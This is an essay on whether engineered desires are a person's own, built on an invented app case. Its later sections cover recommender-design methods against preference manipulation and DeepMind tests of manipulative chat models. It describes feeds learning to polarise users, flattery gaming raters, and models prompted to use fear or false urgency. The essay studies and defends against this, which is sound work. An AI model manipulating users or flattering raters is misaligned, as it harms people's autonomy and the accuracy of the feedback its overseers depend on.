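Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that this would condemn nearly everything people value. He wrote that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody felt a need for literature before there was any, and his own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools employ writers to give children a taste for books, and few people think that makes the taste worthless.

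Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that any producer could, because each one competes with rivals and with the example of the consumer's neighbours. His claim may hold better in some markets than in others. The algorithms in the reward-schedule experiments had no rivals, but they still fell well short of determining what people chose. However, a person who gets her news, shopping advice and reminders from a single assistant has fewer competing influences than Hayek's consumer had.

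Galbraith's argument works best as a limit on what suppliers may claim. A company that created a want cannot cite the customer's satisfaction as proof that creating it was a service. But the customer may since have made the want her own, as Hayek did with his taste for Jane Austen's novels.

### Two years of birdwatching

An invented case helps to compare philosophers' answers. Nora, who has always liked being outdoors, downloads a free app that identifies birds by their song. Now and then it gives her a golden feather, which comes with a 2-dollar café voucher. A program sends most of the feathers in weeks when her records suggest she is losing interest, because its developers trained it to maximise the number of days she opens the app. Nora thinks the timing is random. After six months the company stops giving out feathers. Two years after her first feather, Nora still gets up at five on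 Saturdays to watch wading birds on an estuary. She has let her place in a choir lapse, and she calls birdwatching one of the best things in her life.

The rewards stopped long ago, so she no longer goes to earn them. If she also isn't mistaken about birds or about what else she could be doing, then her underlying preference has changed, and the feathers helped to change it. Philosophers would ask whether the new desire is autonomous, meaning roughly that it is her own and not imposed on her.

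### Being glad to want it

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to be moved by that desire a second-order volition. An unwilling drug addict craves the drug but doesn't want to act on the craving, so when he does, it moves him like an outside force. A willing addict is happy to act on his craving. Nora wants to be someone who gets up for the birds, so on Frankfurt's account the desire is hers, whatever started it.

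Nora may be glad that she wants to go birdwatching, but that doesn't show she could have resisted the desire. As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt's willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, because the desire that moves him only happens to be one he wants to have. If Nora could not stop birdwatching even if she came to hate it, she would be in the same position.

Frankfurt usually calls endorsing a desire "identifying" with it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an ambiguity in that word. If identifying with a desire only means admitting that it is part of oneself, an addict can identify with an unwanted craving. If it requires approving of the desire, the account excludes too much, since Nora's impatience with beginners is her own even though she disapproves of it.

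The most damaging counterexample is a person whose approval was produced by manipulation. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman brought up to believe that women should be subordinate to men. She reflects on her submissive life and judges it a good one, so she meets Frankfurt's condition. Frankfurt's account depends only on how a person's mind is arranged when she acts, and critics object that a manipulator could arrange it to meet the condition. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) examines this objection through a science-fiction story. Nora's app might have produced such approval by telling her every week that she was a born naturalist.

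Frankfurt accepted this consequence, later replying to critics that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, she is morally responsible for what she does with it. Parents also shape their children's characters, yet the children's adult choices are still their own. But Nora can be responsible for acting on a desire that the company was wrong to give her.

### The regress

Requiring Nora to endorse her endorsement doesn't solve the problem, because the app may have influenced that second endorsement too. She would then need a third to support the second, and so on without end.

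Frankfurt first tried to end the series of higher-order desires with a "decisive commitment" to a desire, which was supposed to settle all the higher levels at once. Gary Watson replied in 1975 that this just means refusing to go any higher (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Piper makes the same complaint and adds that a person cannot make a real doubt go away by being decisive.

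Frankfurt's later answer was "satisfaction", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of "restlessness or resistance" towards one's motives. This ends the regress because satisfaction is a state, not another desire that needs approval. But it is little protection against engineering, because Nora would feel no restlessness if the company had engineered her desire well.

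*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes structural responses to the regress, such as Frankfurt's, from procedural ones, such as John Christman's and Alfred Mele's. Christman and Mele both hold that it matters how a person came to have a desire, not only how her desires fit together now.

### Whether she would have resisted

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, sets four conditions for a desire to be autonomous. Applied to Nora, they are:

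1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
3. Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she autonomously chose to expose herself to it.
4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, for example free of contradictions.

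The third condition is meant to stop the regress because it requires only that certain disturbances be absent, and their absence doesn't need a higher-level endorsement.

Nora has trouble meeting the first condition. Christman explains that a person can attend to a desire's development only if a reasonably full description of its causes is available to her, and the company kept its program secret. If someone now tells her everything, whether she meets the second condition depends on whether her past or present judgment counts. Two years ago, when she had choir rehearsal every week, she might have deleted an app designed to keep her coming back. Today she is grateful for it. Christman's wording suggests that her earlier judgment counts, since resisting a desire's development means resisting it while it develops. But he also allows that adults can look back and accept an upbringing they had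 no say in, and Nora could now accept the feathers in the same way.

If today's Nora is the judge, the worry behind the regress returns, because the app helped make her who she is. Christman would reply that this matters only if the influence damaged her ability to reflect. He gives the example of a woman whose culture taught her that wives must be subservient however badly their husbands treat them. She moves somewhere full of opportunities and her abusive husband tells her she may leave whenever she likes, but she stays. Her upbringing never let her weigh her values against reasonable alternatives, so Christman counts her as unfree even though she may leave. The app did no such damage to Nora, who can think clearly about the feathers once she knows about them.

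The 1991 test seems too strict for desires that began badly and turned out well. Suppose a pianist's father bullied her into practising. At forty she still condemns his methods and would have resisted them if she could, but she loves the piano. Under Christman's test, this love would not be autonomous, because the test depends on her attitude to how the love arose, not to the piano itself. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he revised the test to depend on whether the person feels alienated from the desire itself when she considers it in light of its history. The pianist passes, and so would Nora if she were furious with the company but kept her binoculars. The revision fits such cases better, but it gives more weight to how people feel after the influence has changed what they want.

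### Bypassing her judgement

Mele imagines two philosophers in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann works very long hours because, after years of reflection, she values philosophy above almost everything. Beth is as talented but cares more about other things, until her dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses her working life as fully as Ann does. Mele argues that Ann's devotion is autonomous and Beth's isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life, including her ability to examine a value and decline to adopt it.

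Roughly, Mele holds that bypassing undermines a person's autonomy when she did not arrange it, can't in practice shed the new value, and had no earlier values that would support the new one. A smoker who hires a hypnotist therefore remains autonomous if the treatment works, because she arranged it herself.

Nora is more like Ann than Beth. The feathers got her to the estuary, but she learned to tell the birds apart by watching them, and on any Saturday she could have decided it was too cold to go. Her liking for the outdoors supports the new hobby, and she could probably give it up. But the program sent feathers when she was about to lose interest, which is when she might otherwise have asked herself whether to continue. In Mele's story the change is complete and happens all at once, so it gives little guidance on how much of this kind of influence would be too much.

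A standard challenge to historical accounts is the "instant agent", an adult who came into existence a moment ago with a complete set of values. She has no history of reflection, yet she thinks and chooses just as other people do. Mele can reply that his condition rules out a bad history but does not require a good one. Nobody bypassed her capacities, because she had none before she had the values. But this reply has the odd result that a woman brainwashed into having exactly the same mind would not meet the condition, even though the two would have the same abilities and make the same choices.

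*Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (McKenna, 2012) discusses philosophers who use cases like Beth's to argue that nobody acts freely if every action has prior causes. They reason that a manipulated person can meet all the usual conditions for acting freely and still seem unfree, and that people have no more control over ordinary causes than over a manipulator. Anyone who thinks Nora's desire could be her own must either find a relevant difference between a manipulator and an ordinary cause or agree with Frankfurt that even a manipulated person may act freely.

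### Sour grapes

A company can also change what people want by changing what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. Without noticing, a person stops wanting what she can't have, which spares her the frustration. He contrasted it with "character planning", in which she deliberately trains herself to be content with what is available, as the Stoics advised.

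Nora's love of birds is not a case of sour grapes, because the app gave her something new without putting anything else out of reach. Her indifference to the choir may be one, if she lost her place by missing rehearsals and only then decided that choirs were dull. Elster's work suggests a test, because adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the lost option returns, while changes that come from experience tend to last. If the choir offered her the place back and she found that she wanted it, she had probably adapted to losing it. A search for engineered desires should therefore also consider the desires a person has lost.

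Adapting to a loss can also be healthy. A singer who loses her voice may come to love listening to others, without planning to and only because she had no choice, and it would be perverse to deny that this pleasure is hers. One reply is that she has come to value listening more without deciding that singing was worthless, whereas the fox disparages the grapes, a response Elster thought typical of adaptive preferences. This distinction is useful for feeds and assistants that control what people see. A reader who has seen only the Courier for a year and now says she never cared for the Ledger may be doing what the fox did, but a reader who has simply grown fond of the Courier is not.

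### What she would want without the app

A seemingly simpler test is to ask what Nora would want if the app had never existed. Robert Goodin used a similar comparison in 1980 when he defined manipulation as deceptive influence that makes someone act against her "putative will".

The comparison can count too many desires as engineered. Hayek would not have wanted to read Jane Austen if she had never written, so nearly every cultivated taste would count. The comparison can also miss manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation*, against Goodin, that a person can be manipulated into doing what she would have done anyway. If Nora's brother had been about to take her birdwatching, she would have ended up with the same hobby without the company, but the company would still have treated her the same way.

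Defenders of the test can answer the Austen objection by imagining Nora with the same mornings on the estuary but without the timed rewards, rather than without any birds. A company could estimate the effect of the rewards by randomly assigning new users to three groups. One would get the feathers, another would get free bus tickets that led them to go out equally often, and the third would get neither. Suppose the results after two years were as follows.

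| Group | Still go birdwatching |
|---|---|
| Timed feathers | 30% |
| Free bus tickets | 25% |
| Neither | 5% |

The feathers added 25 percentage points compared with offering nothing, so at least 25 of every 30 birdwatchers in the first group took up the hobby because of them. The feathers added only 5 points compared with the bus tickets, so most of the effect would come from getting people to the estuary, where they found that they liked the birds. If the bus-ticket figure were 8 percent instead, the company would have more to explain, because most of the effect would come from the rewards themselves.

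Like the uplift from a coupon, these figures describe groups, not Nora. The bus tickets are also an influence, but an open one that doesn't depend on her moods. Choosing a comparison therefore involves judging which influences are fair.

### Whether satisfying the desire does her any good

A desire can be a person's own without being good for them to satisfy. Derek Parfit distinguished the two in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary drug. Someone offers to inject you with it. From then on, you will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but you will suffer if you go without. You are promised a free supply for life, so you will be able to satisfy the desire every morning.

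Under what Parfit called a summative theory, each satisfied desire adds to a person's welfare in proportion to its strength. The drug would therefore make your life better, because it would give you one strong desire a day and satisfy it. Parfit expected most people to reject that conclusion, and it is hard to see what you would have gained.

Nora enjoys her Saturdays on the estuary, but another part of her hobby resembles the drug. The app counts how many days in a row she has recorded a bird. Adding a day gives her no pleasure, but she would hate to lose her 600-day streak, so she sometimes records a pigeon just before midnight. A system scored on satisfied desires would earn a point each time she extended the streak, and could earn more by giving her other streaks to maintain.

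Parfit considered a "global" theory that counts only preferences about how a life, or a substantial part of it, goes as a whole. You can want each dose and still prefer a life without the addiction, so the theory gives the right answer about the drug. It helps less if the drug, or two years with an app, also makes you prefer the addicted life, which raises the same regress as a problem about welfare.

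Theories that don't depend only on desire avoid this problem. A hedonist would value the Saturdays for the pleasure they bring and the pigeons only for the relief. Other theorists hold that some activities, such as coming to know the natural world, are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggested that it may be best for someone both to take part in worthwhile activities and to want to. On that view, birdwatching benefits Nora even if the company engineered her desire for it. But someone has to decide which activities are worthwhile, and many people would not want an app's developers to do it.

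### Experiences that create new desires

Letting the earlier Nora veto any change in her tastes would go too far, as the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) shows. Some experiences teach people what they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman doesn't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her. She may be delighted afterwards, but she is then judging with values she gained by having the child.

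In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who put off having children because he did not want to become as boring as his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. His earlier and later selves would disagree about whether he chose well, and neither has an obvious claim to overrule the other, but few people would call his new desires engineered.

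Paul suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they will become. That question makes sense only for someone who knows she is choosing. Ullmann-Margalit calls it "opting" when a person knowingly makes a decision that will change her and that she can't easily reverse. She calls it "drifting" when a person reaches the same result through small steps without seeing where they lead, as Nora did over a series of Saturdays.

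Many people have drifted into careers or marriages they are glad of. Nora's case is unusual because a company had a program pushing her along, and could have known from other users' records where the steps usually led. The company could have let her opt, for instance by telling her at the start that the feathers were meant to make her a regular and that many regulars gave up other hobbies.

### Offers that wrong people who want to accept them

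Even if Nora's interest in birdwatching is fully her own and good for her, the company may have wronged her. A friend who lies to get someone to a party has wronged them even if they enjoy it. A gambler may have loved betting since childhood, without any company's influence, but a company could still wrong her by sending a free bet the night after she swore to stop.

Some apparent offers are really threats. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick proposed telling them apart by comparing what happens to a person who refuses with the normal and expected course of events. If refusing would leave her worse off than that, the proposal is a threat. Suppose a company wants a five-star review from Nora, a customer who has two years of records stored with it. Promising her a voucher for the review is an offer, because she loses nothing by refusing. Telling her she may keep her records if she posts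 the review is a threat, however friendly the message sounds, because she would normally expect to keep them anyway.

Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends largely on what counts as normal. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every morning, then one day tells him he can avoid the next beating by doing a task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual mornings, but a threat compared with what morality requires. When the two standards conflict, Nozick would use the one the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. A company can also change what is normal through its own actions. After six months of vouchers, Nora has come to expect them, so a message that she will get the next one only if she shares her location could count as a threat, even though the same message on the first day would have been an offer.

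Grant treats incentives as a form of power, not just a kind of trade, and thinks consent is not enough to justify them. In *Strings Attached* (2012), she also considers whether an incentive serves a legitimate purpose and how it affects people's character. Nora's feathers were easy to ignore, and while she was enjoying herself, the company's purpose roughly matched hers. The two no longer matched when she went out with flu to protect her streak. The free bet does worse by these standards, since its purpose is to make money from the gambler breaking her resolution.

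Susser and colleagues instead define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. They count an open incentive as persuasion if the person can resist it, since she can weigh it like any other reason, and as coercion if she can't. Their example is a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him openly, so they aren't manipulating him. Other friends secretly plan to put him off drinking by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. These friends are manipulating him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

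Nora could see the feathers but not the reason for their timing. Susser and colleagues discuss similar messages that Uber sent to drivers who were about to stop work, telling them, for example, that they were 10 dollars short of earning 330. They judge these messages not manipulative, because they were neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the earnings goals to the dates when each driver's bills were due. The feathers are closer to this hypothetical, since the program secretly responded to signs that Nora was losing interest.

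Critics deny that manipulation has to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples, because the target usually knows exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know they are being made to feel guilty either can't resist, in which case they have been coerced, or can resist and don't, in which case they have been persuaded by bad reasons. This reply is hard to accept for nagging. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging and buys a phone has not faced a threat that left no acceptable alternative, and it would be odd to say that the teenager persuaded her.

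Other definitions try to include both open and hidden cases. Robert Noggle proposes that manipulators induce mistakes, which may be a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a choice against one's own better judgement. The last would cover the parent who gives in and the gambler who takes the free bet. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators are careless about whether their methods reveal reasons to the people they influence. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and treats manipulation as a matter of degree.

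These definitions apply differently to software. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intended the influence to be hidden. The developers of Nora's app may have intended only to increase her days of use, and left a program to find out how. Klenk's account fits this case better, because a program scored on days of use will offer Nora a feather if that keeps her using the app, whether or not the feather gives her any reason to value birds. But his account may be too broad, since a designer who picks cheerful colours for an app seldom thinks about users' reasons either.

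Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong. Sarah Buss argues that it has little to do with autonomy, because a manipulated person still makes her own choice. For Massimo Renzo, the problem is how manipulators use that choice. On his account, they leave a person able to act for reasons but use that ability for their own ends. Nora decided each week whether to go out, and the company used those decisions to reach its target.

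The fact that something was bound to influence a person anyway doesn't justify a company in manipulating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a packed subway carriage. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

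### What each test would need

Some of these accounts would be much easier to apply to a real app than others.

| What to find out | Evidence needed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is she glad to have the desire? | Private, unpaid answers, months after the rewards end | Approval that the system also produced |
| Would she have resisted? | The real timing rules, and the reactions of new users who learn them before they start | How one particular person would have reacted |
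| Did the influence bypass her judgement? | Whether users knew what affected the timing, and whether those who try to stop succeed | Gradual influence, which has no agreed measure |
| Has she written off something she lost? | Her choice when the lost option returns | Losses that nobody can reverse |
| What would she want otherwise? | A random trial with equal experience but no timed rewards, and a long follow-up | Who in the group was affected, and whether the method was fair |
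| Does satisfying the desire benefit her? | Her enjoyment and health, and what she gave up | Disagreement about what is good for people |
| Did the offer wrong her? | What happened to people who refused, who got the offer and when, and what the program's score rewarded | Wrongs that depend on a disputed definition |

Asking people is the easiest of these tests, but their answers alone are weak evidence, because successful manipulation would also produce favorable answers. A cash offer after disclosure, like the one in the book experiment, shows how much someone values a thing but not why she came to value it. Most of the other tests need records that only the company has, such as the timing of each reward and the signals that triggered it.

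Christman's test can be run on people the system has not yet changed. Before new users earn their first feather, the company could show a random half of them a plain description of the program and let them turn it off. If hardly anyone turned it off, that would be a reason to think people like Nora would not have resisted. If half of them turned it off, her gratitude two years later would count for less.

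An existing user who has just learned about the program may be annoyed enough with the company to say she is giving up birdwatching. Researchers should therefore ask separately what she thinks of the company and what she would like to do on Saturday, then check a few months later whether she still goes birdwatching.

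## Design changes that reduce the pull towards influence

Nora's app timed its feathers to her lapses because its developers scored it on the number of days she opened it. With a different score, it might not have interfered with her moods. The simplest change is to shorten the system's planning horizon, but that doesn't remove influence that raises the score immediately. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to address preference changes directly.

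### Penalising shifts that nobody has approved

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that a company estimate how a new feed would change users' preferences before releasing the feed, and lower its score for changes the company has no reason to trust.

The estimate comes from old logs, which record what each person saw and picked, but not what she wanted. The method assumes that the chance of picking an item grows exponentially with how well it fits the person's current preferences. A neural network estimates those preferences from her history, and the method uses them to predict her next pick. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the logs. The company can then test a feed that nobody has used by simulating it. At each step, the feed offers some items, the network simulates a pick,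 and that pick is added to the history.

The company must also decide which preference changes to accept. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they somewhat trust and treat anything far from these as suspect, without trying to define which changes are good. One safe shift is no change from the starting preferences. Another is the drift they would expect if the feed showed items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

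To measure the distance, they take the item a person picked and compare its value to her as she is now, r(now), with its value to her as she would have been after a safe shift. Subtracting a third of each distance from the score gives

r(now) − ⅓[r(now) − r(start)] − ⅓[r(now) − r(random)] = ⅓[r(now) + r(start) + r(random)]

so three versions of the person get an equal say. Suppose angry political posts are worth 9 to the reader they have turned her into, 1 to the reader she was, and 2 to the one she would have become on a random feed. Their average is 4. A varied feed worth 6, 5 and 5 averages 5.3 and wins, though it engages her less.

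Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who behaved more predictably when their preferences were close to either of two tastes, so a feed could get more reward by shifting users towards those tastes. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, measured against each version of their preferences.

| Feed | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
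|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term feed without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items that would have been worth nothing to users under their original preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe shifts, and engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is about 30 percent, which few companies would readily accept. The penalised feed also suited users' original preferences (6.21) better than their later ones (5.28), which hints that it may keep serving old tastes for too long.

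As expected, the penalised feeds did better on the last two columns, because those columns were part of their training score. A harder test assumed that the company had only its learned model of users. A long-term feed trained on that model with the penalty did nearly as well on the simulated users as one trained on the users themselves. The model was less useful for warning of harm, because it underestimated how far the long-term feed without a penalty was from the random-feed drift. The true distance was 8.6, and the model's estimate was 3.5. It still ranked the feeds in the right order, so a company could have used it to choose between them, but not to judge how much harm the worse one would do.

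Real users would be harder to model than simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that a feed optimized over the long term would manipulate users. They also acknowledge that people's choices depend partly on their beliefs about the world, and that they use "preferences" to mean only whatever explains a user's next choice.

Choosing a baseline is harder for people who have used a feed for years. Suppose politics made up 10 percent of what a man watched when he joined a video platform and makes up 50 percent now, but would have reached only 20 percent without the platform's recommendations. If the company uses his current tastes as the baseline, the penalty discourages a new feed from letting him drift back towards 20 percent. His oldest logs are a poor alternative because he was younger then and the platform was already influencing his choices. People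 who never joined may differ from him in other ways. Showing him a random feed now wouldn't reveal how his tastes would have developed either, since it starts from his current tastes and draws on videos that producers made to suit the old algorithm. Audits of behaviour logs have the same problem, because the logs contain too little behaviour that the platform didn't influence. A company could keep a random sample of new users on a simple feed from their first day and use the change in their tastes as the baseline, but that would help only with future users.

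### Cutting the path through the person

A penalty gives a system a reason to keep people near a baseline. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, wanted a system with no reason to move people in any direction. A recommendation can earn clicks by two routes:

- recommendation → click on that item
- recommendation → change in preferences → later clicks

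One method scores an action by how well it serves a person's preferences, without counting the action's effect on those preferences. The developers choose a default action, work out how the person's preferences would develop after it, and score every other action as if her preferences had developed that way. An action may still change her preferences, but that change can't raise or lower the action's score.

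Cutting the path would remove the incentive for the polarising tactic that Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed learned. Showing the left-wing reader a right-wing post lost 0.3 expected clicks at once but could gain 0.8 over 20 later left-wing posts. With the path cut, the developers calculate those later clicks at her original rate, whatever the feed shows, so the gain disappears and the loss of 0.3 remains.

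The method does not prevent influence that is a side effect of a good recommendation. If left-wing posts also make this reader more partisan, the feed will go on showing them because she clicks on them most, and her views will shift just as far as if the system had been trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add the condition that a person's preferences must be "stable", meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to do damage. They compare such preferences to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people meet influences from many sides, but they know of no way to prove it.

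A system trained like this will also exploit changes it had no reason to cause. In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, because the reward is 10 for the short path and 1 for the long way round. An agent trained this way goes the long way, but if the person has fallen in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, a feed might never push anyone towards extreme videos but still readily serve them to a viewer who came to like them on her own.

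Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where selection between copies of a recommender had sped up changes in users' interests. They changed the score used for selection and tried three defaults: interests as they would develop under random recommendations, interests that drift according to a simple rule, and interests fixed at their starting point. All three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. Some drift remained because every simulated user grew more interested in whatever she saw, so even completely random recommendations caused some drift.

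The calculation is harder outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't measure the effect through one route with the other blocked, because nobody can observe the same person both changed and unchanged. Developers again need a model of users, which carries the same risk of missing part of the change.

They also have to decide which parts of a person the system should not try to influence. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty, because they assumed that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. In Nora's app, the feathers affected how often she came back. If its developers had left her return visits unprotected, cutting the path through her interest in birds would have left much of the feathers' effect on the score intact.

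### Asking which changes people would accept

Ashton and Franklin criticise both methods for ignoring whether a person wants to change. Someone who wishes she enjoyed exercise gets no help from a system that penalises departures from her current tastes, and a system whose reward excludes the effects of changing her tastes has no incentive to help her. They consider it harmful for a recommender to keep people in preferences they want to change.

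One proposal is to learn people's meta-preferences, partly by asking for consent in advance. If a recommender can predict how an item would change someone, it can show her the prediction and let her decline. Film ratings already do something similar by warning viewers about violence or sex before the film starts. The recommender could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes. If it infers from her viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, she can say she doesn't recognise that taste, and the system can treat that viewing as an anomaly.

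To ask for consent, the company needs the same predictions as the penalty method, and they may be just as unreliable. Asking about single items would also miss most of the influence that matters, because one long report won't make the news reader care about foreign affairs, but a year of them might. A more useful question would describe the expected change over time: "If you keep this setting, politics will probably grow from a tenth of your reading to about half. Do you want that?"

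A system that scores better when a person says yes also has an incentive to influence her answer, either by wording the question warmly or by changing what she thinks of her own tastes before it asks. Ashton and Franklin use an example to show why meta-preferences may be steadier than tastes. Passing a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness might change both. It is less clear whether talking to an assistant every day for years would change only her tastes or her meta-preferences too.

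Recording a user's permission before she first uses the system would protect her answer from the system's influence, but would also hold her to a view she may have outgrown. One compromise is to let her withdraw permission at any time, but to accept new or wider permission only if someone outside the system has asked her for it. This still fails if the system has slowly changed what she approves of, because she would give that person the same answer she would give the system.

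### Separating the person who asks from the system that gains

The drinks machine that bribed people to say "coffee" asked the question, recorded the answer and scored itself by the result. A company could instead have a survey firm ask the question for a fixed fee, so that the firm has no reason to lead people towards an answer. But if the firm's records still determine the machine's score, the machine can raise its score by bribing people before the firm arrives. The design therefore needs both a neutral questioner and a score based on answers that the machine's actions can't affect.

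Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals reduce the incentive to influence people by cutting the same kind of causal path between a system's actions and its score. In these proposals, the path runs through a person's answer or the reward function instead of her preferences. One proposal learns a model of what she wants, then freezes it and uses it for all later scoring, which risks locking in old tastes. Another scores the system by what it would have learned if it had not acted, which is close to Armstrong and colleagues' uninfluenceable learning.

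A third design change, which Uesato and colleagues called decoupled approval in 2020, separates the action a system takes from the action people judge. Suppose an assistant drafts two replies independently, sends one to the user and asks her to rate the other. If a flattering reply puts her in a generous mood, she gives a higher rating to whichever draft she is judging. Plain drafts benefit as often as flattering ones, so training does not favour flattery for its effect on her mood. The method does not improve her judgement, though, so if she likes a flattering draft when she reads it for rating, that draft gets the better score and training may still favour flattery.

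One way to check whether rewards influenced people's answers is to ask them again after the rewards stop. For example, a company could offer a 5-dollar credit to a random half of its readers, and once the offer ends, an outside firm could ask all the readers, without paying them, which newspaper they would choose at equal prices.

| | Offered the credit | Never offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the Courier while the credit runs | 60% | 30% |
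| Prefer the Courier three months after it ends | 35% | 30% |

The credit added 30 points, and 25 of them disappeared when it ended. The remaining 5 could reflect a changed belief, a habit or a preference shift. To tell which, the company would also need to test what people choose when they have equal information and can switch easily.

Making the later answer part of the system's score would be a mistake. Scoring the system on what people say three months after the money stops removes the benefit of using payments to get answers that fade, but it rewards the system for changing people's answers in ways that last. The follow-up works better as an audit whose results go to the people who decide whether to keep the system running. Those people also need some independence, since a company that pays for the survey can stop hiring firms that bring it bad news.

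### Testing models on people before release

Developers of chat models have also begun to measure how well their models can manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets this threshold at the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this level exploratory. A lower "alert threshold" is meant to give warning before a model reaches it.

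A model that crosses the alert threshold triggers a review, which may lead to new safeguards. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the main threshold still far off, it may move the alert threshold instead. Before releasing a model that reaches the main threshold outside the company, it must make a case to its own governance bodies, which judge whether the safeguards are adequate. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says the update brings improvements but still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

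Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early test with 610 people in Britain. In the test, 421 people talked to a model that was instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards arguing for one side. The researchers measured people's views before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective, and the company reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold. The report's text doesn't give a number for that threshold, so outsiders can't tell how wide the margin was.

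The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues tested the same model in Britain, the United States and India, and added decisions about money and health. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary 1,000 dollars, or a similar local sum, between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a small real bonus on their plan. In the health task, they chose between two invented supplements. A third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another third talked to a model with the same goal but instructions not to deceive. The rest read cards with one-sided information instead.

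| Topic | Compared with the cards | Effect of adding manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both models changed more minds and led more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened existing views more often, but reversed no more of them |
| Public policy | Both models moved beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Health | Only the model told to manipulate reversed more people's views | Reversed more views; without the techniques, the model strengthened views less than the cards did |

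In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8 percent from the other model. The extra attempts made little difference there. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were, if anything, less likely to change people's minds, while those that maligned other groups were more likely to do so. These are correlations, and a model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so passing a test in Britain does not show that a model would pass one in India.

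The funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants had no settled taste for them, and mostly their beliefs changed. The researchers also measured the outcomes in the same session. The comparison with cards may overstate how well the models manipulate people, because a conversation can hold people's attention and answer their questions in ways a card can't.

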